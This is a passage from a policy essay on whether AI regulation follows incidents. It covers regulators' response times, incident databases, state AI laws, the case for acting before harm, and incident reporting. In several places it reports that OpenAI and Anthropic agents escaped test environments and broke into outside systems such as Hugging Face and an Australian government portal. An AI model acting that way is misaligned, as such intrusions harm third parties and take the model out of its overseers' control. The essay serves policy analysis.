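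The breaches may have had more effect on what the guidance covers. The May workshop dealt with many kinds of AI incidents, including attacks on AI systems, misuse and malfunction. The October text concentrates on agents that go beyond their instructions during training and evaluation, as happened at OpenAI and Anthropic. The agencies do not say that the breaches led them to narrow the subject, but that is the most likely explanation.

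### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

The FTC used a long-standing power. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation, begun that summer, into possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

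Unlike the accord and the guidance, a subpoena is compulsory, and the FTC can ask a court to enforce it. The FTC was therefore the only federal agency legally compelling developers to explain their incidents. Its demands concerned safety incidents in general, but the public record does not establish whether the July breach prompted the investigation or came after it had begun.

Where the FTC's investigation could lead is also unclear. The agents entered the systems of companies and public bodies, not those of consumers who had bought ChatGPT or Claude. After its Rytr decision, the FTC would also have to explain why an incident that did little harm was unfair. A deception case looks more promising, if the documents show that a company told customers its safeguards were better than its own staff believed. The FTC sent OpenAI a similarly broad demand in 2023, and no charges are known to have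 resulted.

### An apology to Australia

In Australia, an agent breached a government system, and the government learned of it late and in a way that seemed careless. OpenAI publicly apologised for how it had handled the breach and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation.

The cause of the company's apology is clear, but the apology was voluntary. Australia's general data breach law would have been of limited use here, because it requires the organisation that holds the data to notify. The law was not designed for an outside developer whose agent breaks in, though that developer may be the only party that knows what happened. The Commission, by comparison, heard about the Hugging Face breach before the public did. The AI Act's reporting duty may not have covered that breach, but it gave OpenAI an office to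 notify and a reason to do so.

### OpenAI's request to California

OpenAI, whose agents had caused the Hugging Face breach, asked California to strengthen SB 53. Companies rarely ask for stricter duties for themselves. OpenAI may have had commercial as well as public-spirited reasons, since it had already publicly disclosed the breach and a wider law would require its competitors to disclose any of their own.

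The request does not seem to have changed the law so far. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still described SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident as narrow. Timing was part of the problem, because California's legislature stops passing ordinary bills at the end of August in an election year. That was less than two months after the breach, so an amendment would probably have to wait until 2027.

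Drafting a change would not have taken long, because SB 1047 already contained a definition based on risk. But Governor Newsom, who had vetoed that bill and whose term ends in January 2027, was still in office, and supporters of a change had no injured person to bring to a hearing.

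## What the cases show when they are compared

In the thirteen cases below, some officials acted within days of an AI incident, others took years, and a few acted when no incident had occurred. Response times run from the event to the first formal step, such as an order, a vote or a signature, and exclude statements and informal contacts.

| Event | Time to first formal action | Legal hook | Did the hook require harm already done? | Stated or reported reason | Did the action last? |
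|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak at OpenAI, March 2023 | 10 days (Italy's order) | GDPR emergency power | No, a likely violation was enough | No legal basis for training, poor notice, false output, no age checks | Lifted after four weeks, once OpenAI made changes |
| Fake Biden robocall, January 2024 | 18 days (FCC ruling) | Telephone law of 1991 | No, the FCC was interpreting the law | AI voices are "artificial" | Yes |
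| Cruise car drags a pedestrian, October 2023 | 22 days (California's suspension) | State permit rules | No, an unreasonable risk was enough | Unsafe cars and withheld information | Yes |
| Rite Aid's false matches, 2012–2020 | More than 3 years after the company stopped | FTC Act | Yes, or likely injury | Injury to innocent shoppers | Yes |
| ChatGPT calls Arve Hjalmar Holmen a murderer | None 20 months after his complaint | GDPR accuracy rule | No, false data is enough | No decision yet | No action |
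| Grok undresses people in photographs, December 2025 | About 3 weeks (British minister's signature) | Offence passed in June 2025 | No | Abuse by Grok's users | Yes |
| School deepfakes, October 2023 | 19 months (Take It Down Act) | New law | Not applicable | Intimate images shared without consent | Yes |
| Death of Sewell Setzer, February 2024 | 20 months (California's SB 243) | New law | Not applicable | Children's safety | Yes |
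| OpenAI and Anthropic models enter outside systems, disclosed July 2026 | About 3 months (EU requests to both companies) | EU AI Act | No | Need for facts about the incidents | Still open |
| No incident: Rytr's review writer | – | FTC Act | No, likely injury was enough | Customers could deceive people with it | No, the FTC set it aside |
| No incident: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | – | Export control law | No | Adversaries might exploit a loophole | No, withdrawn after 18 days |
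| No incident: California's SB 53 | – | New law | Not applicable | Advances in AI capabilities | Yes |
| No incident: Britain's AI Safety Institute | – | None needed | Not applicable | Severe risks from frontier models | Yes, under a new name |

Few of these legal grounds strictly required an injury. The FTC Act comes closest, but it also covers injury that is only likely. Most of the grounds for enforcement did require that a company had already broken a rule, or appeared to have.

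Actions that followed an incident seem to have lasted better than the others, but thirteen well-known cases are too few to establish that. The Rytr order and the reporting duties President Biden imposed on frontier developers did not follow incidents, and both ended after a change of administration. But a court also annulled the Italian authority's €15 million fine, which did follow one.

### Ten, eighteen and twenty-two days

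Italy's order came 10 days after the leak at OpenAI (20 to 30 March 2023). The FCC ruling came 18 days after the robocalls (21 January to 8 February 2024), and California suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the collision (2 to 24 October 2023).

These lags depend heavily on the starting date. Regulators look quick if the count begins with the incident, but may look slow if it begins with the underlying problem. The faults that the Italian authority cited dated back at least to ChatGPT's launch, 120 days before the order. The FCC had opened its inquiry into AI voices 85 days before it voted. California's DMV, however, had the full Cruise video for only 11 days before it acted.

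The three cases are also among the fastest, which is partly why people cite them. The FTC, by contrast, brought its case against Rite Aid more than a decade after the company first used facial recognition.

### Why enforcement cases follow incidents

Enforcement cases are weak evidence about what worries regulators, because most enforcement law applies only after a breach or an injury. Similarly, charges for completed crimes don't show whether prosecutors care about preventing crime.

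A hypothetical example shows how the pattern can mislead. Suppose that 60 companies have sold AI products that injured someone, and that the law lets a regulator act only against those 60, but it has enough staff for only 20 cases. Thirty of the companies make highly capable models, and officials worry about what such models might do next, so they bring 16 of their 20 cases against those companies. All 20 cases follow an injury, even though fears about capability influenced which companies the officials chose.

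Now suppose the officials have no such worry and simply choose the 20 injuries with the worst headlines. The share of cases that follow an injury is still 100 percent, because the law allows officials to choose only cases in which someone was injured.

Their motive can be seen only by comparing the companies they pursued with the ones they left alone. In the first version, they pursued 16 of the 30 makers of highly capable models (53 percent), but only 4 of the other 30 companies (13 percent). To make the same comparison for a real regulator, outsiders would need a list of the cases it could have brought but did not, which they rarely have.

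Regulators have to choose which AI risks to pursue. Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, expect reports of these risks to outgrow what supervisors can handle. Their simulations suggest that supervisors who prioritize the most dangerous risks, which experts tend to report, may neglect problems that ordinary users report. Capability fears could therefore strongly influence enforcement without ever being the official ground for a case. The FTC's 2023 demand to OpenAI hints at this, since the agency asked about weapons as well as ordinary harms.

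Some cases, such as the Italian order, the FCC ruling and the British deepfake offence, largely avoid the selection problem because officials had the power to act before the incident. In all three, officials waited, then acted soon after something went wrong. Since they could legally have acted earlier, the incident is the most likely reason for the timing.

The same test also produces counterexamples, such as Italy's blocks on Replika and DeepSeek and Ireland's intervention against Meta's training plans, none of which followed a single dated incident.

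### Incidents that led to no official action

Even a complete list of official actions would leave out the incidents that officials ignored. Without knowing how many there were, nobody can say how likely an incident is to lead to regulation. Suppose ten incidents of the same kind each led to an order. The rate would be 100 percent if no others occurred, but only 1 percent if there were a thousand in total.

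There are far more recorded incidents than well-known cases. The numbering in the AI Incident Database had reached 1,828 by mid-November 2026, and the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 entries that month.

Much of the tenfold difference comes from how the two collections work. Human editors review submissions to the AI Incident Database, while the OECD uses software to sort news reports. The OECD also counts hazards, meaning events or circumstances that could plausibly lead to harm. In November these included a forecast that AI might cost Germany 800,000 jobs over 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data centre components, neither of which could have been grounds for an enforcement case.

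Both collections depend heavily on the press. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, warn that the AI Incident Database favours surprising or controversial events and draws almost entirely on English-language media. A few people submit hundreds of reports each. The editors' interests also affect which incidents are added. Atherton (2026), who writes the database's regular summaries, explains that the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 included a cluster from Kosovo because editors sometimes collect older cases on one subject or place.

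Growth in the counts is just as hard to interpret. The OECD monitor recorded about 20 incidents and hazards a month in 2018 and more than 500 a month by late 2023, according to Cebrian and colleagues. Abraham, Chen and colleagues point out in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) that such a rise can mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that journalists report on it more. Reports also arrive late, so counts for the most recent months are always too low. The average delay was 170 days for the 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents in their study.

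The press and the databases can also amplify each other. Abraham and colleagues describe a blog post in which the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, *The Guardian* attributed a similar claim to a "study".

These biases probably make ordinary incidents look more dominant than they are. A deepfake victim can go to a journalist, but a model's misbehaviour inside a laboratory usually becomes public only if the company discloses it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that AI, unlike older high-risk industries, has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses. Even outside the laboratory, a record may depend on one organisation choosing to publish. Incident 1,828 is in the database because Epoch AI, a research group, reported that agents run by a safety-testing firm had tried to exploit Epoch's website.

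### What happened after the recorded incidents

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of what happens after AI incidents. It used a language model to extract and classify the responses reported in 9,705 entries from three incident collections. The model found no response in 2,803 entries (29 percent), although some of those did not describe an AI incident. Among the 6,893 entries it classified, 33.5 to 44.6 percent mentioned action involving a court, the police or a regulator, depending on the collection. That is roughly a quarter to a third of all entries.

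The share of incidents in which an authority acted against an AI company must be smaller than the legal category's share, because that category also includes private lawsuits and arrests of criminals who used AI. The press is also more likely to report a lawsuit or fine than an engineering fix, which would inflate the category. But some official actions may be missing, because each entry rests on a single news article, often the first, which would miss an order issued months later. It seems safe to say that most recorded incidents lead to no official action against the company, but not to give a percentage.

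Companies respond more often. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* found signs of a recall, suspension or removal in 57.5 percent of its 480 incidents, usually after harm had occurred and under outside pressure. Journalists, users, regulators and other outsiders had discovered 95 percent of the incidents. The study relied partly on keyword searches and excluded scams and malicious misuse, so its figures don't describe AI incidents in general. But they suggest one reason for official inaction, which is that regulators have less left to do when a company withdraws a product quickly, as Google did with Gemma after a senator complained.

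Richards and colleagues asked which incidents provoke a reaction. Only 48 of 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database had a report that editors had tagged as a response. The tag is a poor measure of official action because it was meant for statements by the companies responsible, and editors began using it only in 2023. Only five of the 163 tagged reports met the database's own definition of a response.

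Incidents with no known developer or operator made up 9.4 percent of the database but 29 percent of the incidents with responses. About four in five of these anonymous incidents involved deepfakes, and they produced the strongest demands for new laws. Richards and colleagues suggest that people demanded legislation because victims had nobody to hold responsible. Large technology companies had to answer to officials when an existing law applied, but otherwise offered little more than a statement. Wrongful arrests and other harms from governments' own use of AI drew almost no response, even though the responsible party was known.

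The success rate of capability arguments is also unknown, because nobody keeps a database of the warnings about advanced AI that governments ignored. There must be thousands. It would be unfair to count those against capability arguments while judging incidents only by the famous cases that led to action.

### Starting from the laws

Counting laws avoids part of this problem, because every enacted law is on the public record whether or not an incident came before it. American states pass enough AI laws to make a count useful.

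MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counted 1,208 state AI bills in 2025, of which 144 became law. According to its *2025 State of State AI Policy*, 67 of the new laws (46 percent) dealt with deepfakes, while only two, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, regulated the safety of frontier models. Another 22 applied only to the public sector, and 27 imposed no obligations.

Totals vary with the definition of an AI law. In *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues counted 159 for the same year. The difference is much too small to change the comparison between deepfakes and frontier safety.

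Companion chatbots are a closer comparison for frontier models because California and New York each passed one law on each subject in 2025. By 1 July 2026, states had enacted 109 more AI laws, 14 of them on companion chatbots (Brennen, 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*). Illinois was the only state close to enacting a full frontier safety law. Connecticut adopted only one part of such a law, protection for whistleblowers.

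By the autumn, many more states had companion bot laws than frontier AI laws. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve states with companion bot laws, using a narrower definition than Brennen's. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists three states with frontier laws.

The deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots are an obvious explanation, but federal politics also favoured the chatbot laws. President Trump's December 2025 order against burdensome state AI laws named child safety, but not frontier safety, as an area the federal government should leave to the states. Brennen thinks chatbots would have attracted attention regardless, but the order may have widened the gap between chatbot and frontier safety laws.

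Counting laws also exaggerates the gap in regulation between deepfakes and frontier models, because one frontier law can cover much more of its subject than one deepfake law. Few companies develop frontier models, and California's law already applies to the largest of them, so a second state adds little by copying it. Deepfake laws often create criminal offences, and each state has to write its own if it wants its prosecutors to enforce them.

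Laws about ordinary harms can also pass without an ordinary incident behind them. By July 2026, states had passed at least six laws restricting how health insurers use AI and several on prices that software adjusts automatically, and no single event clearly explains either group. A long record of incidents is also not enough to secure a law when a proposal loses political support. Discrimination by algorithms is among the best-documented AI harms, yet Brennen and colleagues report that all of the dozens of broad bills against it failed in 2025, and Colorado cut back its own law the next year.

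Besides incidents and capability arguments, a dispute over who may regulate AI can trigger legislation. Brennen and colleagues suggest that the Trump administration's attempt to stop states from enforcing AI laws helped set off New York's RAISE Act. If so, the dispute helped determine when the act passed, though capability arguments shaped its content.

### How the three versions of the claim hold up

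Of the three versions, the timing version is the strongest for enforcement. Incidents often determine when regulators act, though not always. Italy's order, the FCC ruling and the Cruise suspension all came soon after an incident, although officials could have used the same powers earlier. But the FTC chose when to conduct its 2024 sweep, and no event prompted Italy's block on Replika.

The claim that incidents determine what regulators demand has less support. California's demands followed from the Cruise collision, but none of the nine conditions that Italy set for ChatGPT concerned the leak. Once an investigation starts, regulators tend to pursue whatever breaches of the law they find. An incident is not necessary even for enforcement, as the Replika block and the American directive against two Claude models show. Enforcement depends on a breach of the law or a danger that the law recognises,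 and an incident is only one way for officials to notice either.

The claim that incidents shape the content of rules is much more persuasive for statutes, because legislators have more freedom than regulators to write a rule around a particular victim's experience. They did so with SB 243 and the removal deadline in the Take It Down Act. The claim that incidents influence when rules are adopted also holds for these two laws, but not for SB 53, which came after a veto and an expert report.

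SB 53 and the EU's rules for the most capable models also show that ordinary incidents are not necessary for legislation. American states still pass far more laws about familiar harms than about frontier safety, and victims probably account for some of the difference. The counts can't separate victims' influence from that of party politics, federal pressure and how easy each kind of law is to write.

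The claim is weakest for institutions. All three versions of it fail for the British and American AI safety institutes, which were not created in response to an incident. Neither institute had powers of compulsion, but governments do not always need an incident before they create an institution with such powers. The EU's AI Office can fine frontier developers under rules that legislators adopted before any frontier incident.

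Australia may become the first clear case on the other side. According to an AI-written entry in the OECD monitor, dated 10 November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced an AI safety regulator after an OpenAI agent breached a health department website that June. The regulator would enforce safety standards, require rapid incident reports and impose penalties. Rapid reporting would address OpenAI's delay in that case, so the plan fits both the timing and the content versions of the claim. The breach injured nobody, which counts against the view that governments create powerful institutions only after visible harm.

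## Whether frontier oversight should wait for an incident

Australia is planning its regulator after a breach, whereas California passed SB 53 before one. Which order is better depends partly on the kind of rule. A ban on releasing certain models could do a lot of damage if legislators misjudge the danger, but a duty to report safety tests does much less harm if the danger turns out to be small. People on the two sides of this debate often have different rules in mind.

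### The case for waiting

In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024), who thinks the risks are real, makes one of the better arguments for waiting. He looked back on two years in which safety advocates had tried to use the policy window that ChatGPT opened, and thought they had tried to regulate systems that did not yet exist, such as models that could help with large cyberattacks or escape their users' control.

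Leicht thinks advocates of strict AI rules have lost credibility. They have to describe vivid dangers to win support, and officials remember the worst scenario better than the caveats. He says some officials came away with an exaggerated sense of how soon AI could help people make pathogens. When evidence then suggested that the current risk was limited, the advocates who had stressed it looked unreliable.

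Early rules also impose burdens at once, while their benefit is to prevent a disaster that might have happened years later. That makes them unpopular and gives opponents a reason to organise. Leicht noted that many critics of SB 1047, California's first frontier bill, kept opposing it after its sponsors made real concessions, and he expected them to be better prepared next time. He would have used the first policy window for AI safety institutes, which build expertise and attract less opposition.

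Other critics worry more about writing mistakes into law. *AI regulation is coming to your state*, from the American think tank FREOPP, warns that rigid rules for a technology that changes fundamentally every 18 months will "regulate the last generation of AI" while the next escapes scrutiny. It defends a wait-and-see approach and prefers laws aimed at a specific harm, such as the Take It Down Act. In *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, Thierer (2025) asked Congress for a moratorium to prevent premature AI regulation. His statement to a House hearing a month later, *Adam Thierer Testimony*, lists powers that already apply to AI, including consumer protection law, civil rights law and product recalls.

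Existing law works for many ordinary harms, as the FTC showed with Rite Aid, but it does not clearly oblige a developer to report that its model has broken into another company's systems. Thierer also supports some government involvement with frontier models. According to the R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review*, he recommended in September 2025 that the federal government give NIST and the renamed American safety institute more authority to help develop standards for them. He objected that states were writing highly technical rules without the capacity to do it well.

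Events since 2024 count against parts of Leicht's argument. California passed SB 53, from the same sponsor, a year after the veto, and New York and Illinois followed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the heaviest state proposals failed while more moderate ones became law. The early fight evidently did not use up all the political support, though it may have used up some, since organised opposition is one likely reason the laws that passed are weak.

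The systems that Leicht said did not yet exist also arrived quickly. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face nineteen months after he published the essay. New York's RAISE Act will need about that long just to go from passage by the legislature to taking effect. A legislature that starts work when the danger becomes visible may therefore finish one or two generations of models too late. Leicht conceded that his view is less persuasive if dangerous capabilities arrive in sudden jumps, without smaller incidents first.

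Salib (2025), a law professor, found it puzzling that writers who expect AI disasters, and who want targeted laws to prevent them, keep opposing the actual bills. Any one bill may deserve opposition, but if people support such laws only in principle, the laws will take as long to pass as if those people had rejected them.

### How a demand for evidence can prevent its collection

Many opponents of early rules say they would support regulation once there is good evidence of danger. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that requiring such evidence first can prevent it from ever appearing.

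Developers know the most about their models and choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in early 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Other harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, so there is little evidence of them even if they are serious. A clean record is also weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. If companies will produce proof of danger only when a law requires it, legislators who wait for that proof before acting could wait indefinitely.

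Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They accept that thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules generate the missing evidence.

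They list 15 such measures, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine. The United States had adopted one, a government institute.

Most of the measures require companies to record dangers that their lawyers would rather they didn't. Companies can then no longer protect themselves by staying ignorant, and courts can compare a company's precautions with those of its competitors.

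Developers might object that 15 duties are a heavy burden and that the information could lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that the leading companies have already promised to carry out the most demanding of these duties. They add that if the information leads to stricter rules, it will be because people found it persuasive. I find the second answer convincing in principle, though it won't reassure a company that expects to be sued.

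They are too quick to call the cost of mistakenly making some companies register "practically negligible". That may be true of one register, but developers now face several state laws with different deadlines. A process rule also yields only the information its drafters thought to request. SB 53 consists largely of process rules, and its threshold still did not cover the Hugging Face breach. In Europe, LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report an earlier incident involving the software service RubyGems in May 2026, and attributes such gaps partly to uncertainty about what the law covers.

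The approach has nonetheless gained support in Congress. In July 2026, members of both parties backed the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require transparency, independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

### Lessons from tobacco, oil and the early internet

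The experts whom Governor Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047 reached a similar position, although Fei-Fei Li, who co-led the group, and Rishi Bommasani, one of its two lead writers, had both signed a 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticise. They argued there that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt highly committal policies. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) count simulations, adversarial tests and history as evidence too. They point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. They recommend transparency, outside assessment and incident reporting, but endorse no particular bill.

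Their historical argument rests on three main cases, which support different conclusions.

The internet's designers built it for a small community of people who trusted each other, although researchers were already calling for better security in the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student released the Morris worm, a program that spread to between 5 and 10 percent of all connected machines within a day. A court convicted him, but the underlying weaknesses remained and became much harder to remove once businesses depended on the network. The case is good evidence that early design choices are hard to undo, but it gives little reason to think that a regulator in 1975 would have known which design to require, and a wrong choice would have been just as hard to undo.

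The tobacco case is about companies concealing evidence of harm. By the 1950s several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the companies' own research had found the same link, yet the first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on the packet. The case is a strong argument for compulsory disclosure, but it offers little guidance on whether to act on a forecast, because smokers were already dying in large numbers.

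The oil industry is the closest match. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas, long before most people could notice any damage. ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company told the public that the science was uncertain. The forecasts were good enough to act on, but the industry kept them from the public.

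The comparison has two weaknesses. Climate researchers could build on well-understood physics, whereas AI experts looking at the same evidence disagree about whether severe harm is months or decades away. AI developers have also behaved differently from oil companies, at least sometimes. Bommasani and colleagues themselves quote OpenAI's April 2025 warning that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, and they say they do not assume AI companies share the motives of tobacco and oil companies.

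Three shorter examples (pesticides, building codes and seat belts) show that an industry can thrive under safety rules. Those rules dealt with familiar dangers, so they can't show that regulating before anyone is hurt is worthwhile.

None of the six cases involves early rules that later proved stricter than necessary, as the 1976 recombinant DNA guidelines did. Those guidelines suggest that an early mistake can do little harm if the people who made it can correct it.

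### The price of a three-year delay

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a severe AI event is 5 percent a year and legislators put off a law for three years. The chance of three years without a severe event is 0.95³, or about 86 percent, so the chance of at least one before the law exists is about 14 percent.

That figure overstates the harm of waiting, because it assumes that the rules would prevent every such event. If they only reduced the yearly chance from 5 to 4 percent, the three-year chance would still be 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5 percent, and the delay would add 2.7 percentage points. If a severe event would cost $100 billion, avoiding the delay would be worth about $2.7 billion. Rules that cost society more than roughly $900 million a year would then do more harm than good over those three years.

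Legislators who wait might also write better rules. Suppose they would know enough after three years to write rules that halve the original risk, to 2.5 percent a year.

| Course of action | Yearly chance, years 1–3 | Yearly chance, years 4–10 | Chance of at least one event in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak rules now, with no revision | 4% | 4% | 34% |
| No rules for three years, then better ones | 5% | 2.5% | 28% |
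| Weak rules now, better ones after three years | 4% | 2.5% | 26% |

Waiting for an incident is better than adopting weak rules that nobody can change, but worse than adopting weak rules that legislators later improve. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether legislators would improve them. Leicht's argument implies that an early fight over rules makes this less likely. Casper and colleagues would answer that legislators who wait without any reporting rules won't learn much in the meantime.

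The calculation also assumes that the danger stays constant, although it may rise as models improve. And a price of $100 billion makes no sense for a catastrophe from which society could not recover. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers whom Casper and colleagues quote, reject all such estimates because there are no past data to calibrate them. They are right that nobody knows whether 5 percent is realistic. But a legislature that waits is also relying on an estimate that the chance is low enough to accept.

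### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some critics object to early action on catastrophic risk because they think it draws attention away from existing harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives have that effect on the public.

Three online experiments in 2024 had 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

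The headlines about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants in every group considered more likely. The only sign of distraction was in the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

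The experiments are good evidence about people who have just read a few headlines, but legislators and regulators have limited time and money, so a new priority could displace an old one even if nobody's opinions change. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, lists funding and regulatory attention among the questions the experiments leave open. The legislative record gives little support to the distraction theory, though. California enacted SB 53 and its law on companion chatbots in the same autumn, and American states have passed far more laws on deepfakes than on frontier models.

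Warnings of extinction may be less effective than the people issuing them hope. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when the message is about nearby harms, such as lost jobs or damage to mental health.

### Warning shots that people miss or misread

Waiting is much safer if a warning shot will come before anything worse. Leicht has doubts about early regulation, but he does not think anyone should count on a warning shot. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, he compares the hope for one to France's Maginot Line. German aggression in the 1930s alarmed the French, but they responded with fortifications suited to the previous war, and in 1940 the German army went around them.

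He gives several reasons why a useful shock might never come. Safeguards may stop amateurs from misusing AI, so the first successful attack could come from a skilled group and do enormous damage. Job losses might build up too slowly to make headlines. Even a sudden disaster might not look like an AI problem, since an attack by hackers with AI help resembles one by unusually good hackers, and investigators can take years to trace a pathogen. Or the first shock might be something marginal, such as a deepfake that causes a stock market panic. Legislators would then write rules about deepfakes, and later shocks would have less effect because the parties had already taken their positions.

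In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad software update. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have lost interest. Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks a warning shot works only if people already know what such an event would mean, can recognise it quickly and have an obvious next step. The writer Gwern similarly calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation".

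A commenter on Elmore's post objected that the right strategy does depend on whether policy changes in sudden jumps. If policy does change that way, the commenter argued, advocates should have finished proposals ready and avoid claims that could lose them influence before the opportunity comes. Elmore agreed but replied that an event will not persuade people unless someone has done the groundwork.

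A shock could even increase enthusiasm for AI. According to *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), which favours a halt to frontier development, governments that see AI win battles are likely to want more of it, and the natural response to an AI cyberattack is to buy AI defences.

The breaches of 2026 partly tested these predictions. Leicht's earlier claim that near misses have very little political effect now looks too strong, given how the EU and Australia responded, though he was closer to the truth about new legislation. The feared confusion over causes did not arise in these cases, but only because the developers identified their own models. Someone who used a model to attack a power grid would have no reason to identify it.

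### Shocks that did produce agreements

Some disasters have led to binding international law within months. The Option Space, a publication on AI and geopolitics, compared several of them to find out why.

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, radioactive fallout spread across much of Europe. Within five months, governments had negotiated two binding conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance. They could work so fast because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed. The Soviet Union was a member, both sides in the Cold War trusted the agency's experts, and its staff knew how to draft treaties. The notification convention resembles what Casper and colleagues call a process rule, because it specifies what a country must tell others after an accident.

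The ozone agreement took longer to prepare. Scientists warned in 1974 that certain industrial chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, and manufacturers resisted regulation for about a decade. The discovery of a hole over Antarctica in 1985 made the problem urgent, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. By then a United Nations body had set up the legal framework, and the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes and stopped opposing controls.

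More severe shocks have sometimes achieved less. Governments agreed to write a pandemic treaty in December 2021, well into the COVID-19 pandemic. They finished it in 2025, without the United States, and it has no direct enforcement powers. The 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan. Three Mile Island produced no treaty either, though it did prompt American nuclear operators to set up a system for inspecting each other, which operators worldwide copied after Chernobyl.

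The Option Space concludes that agreement is most likely when a competent institution already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' interests align and a solution is ready. These conditions come from a few famous cases, so they are only a rough guide. A shock is not always necessary, since governments negotiated the Antarctic and Outer Space treaties before any major disaster.

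The OpenAI and Anthropic breaches met the condition of a clear cause, and OpenAI's breach of an Australian government portal also crossed a border. The other conditions are harder to meet for AI. The United States and China are competing to build the most capable systems, and governments have no equivalent of the atomic energy agency to draft a treaty if one of those systems causes a disaster.

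## Ways to put oversight in place before a serious incident

Governments can prepare for a serious frontier incident in at least four ways. They can make developers report small events, give officials emergency powers in advance, draft laws before there is enough support to pass them, and use privacy and consumer law to build up regulators who understand AI.

A hypothetical case helps to compare these routes. A developer in California is testing an agent when it leaves the test environment, enters another company's server, reads a few files and causes no loss. Several real events in 2026 were much like this, and Fischer and Presta observe that companies still decide what to report after such events, as well as when and how.

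### Reporting events that harmed nobody

Officials learn little from a law that requires reports only of serious harm, because most incidents don't cause any. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18 percent did minor or temporary harm and less than 1 percent did major harm.

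GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that the research organisation published in September 2026, recommends seven changes to the rules in American states and the EU:

- extend compulsory reporting to near misses
- include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
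- require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to whoever is responsible for it
- specify which data developers must preserve
- try out safe harbours, which give legal protection to companies that report early and candidly
- require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry

The first two changes would almost certainly have brought the Hugging Face breach under California's law. The third matters more in Europe, where OpenAI notified the authorities but no rule required an outside investigation. The fourth would matter most when no developer comes forward, because a company under attack from an unknown agent may not know whom to call.

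Wei and Heim looked at incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe any reporting system by seven choices its designers must make: whether the aim is to learn from incidents or hold someone accountable; who sends and receives reports; whether to cover safety, rights or security; whether an event has to have caused harm; whether reporting is compulsory; whether reporters can stay anonymous; and what the recipient does with a report.

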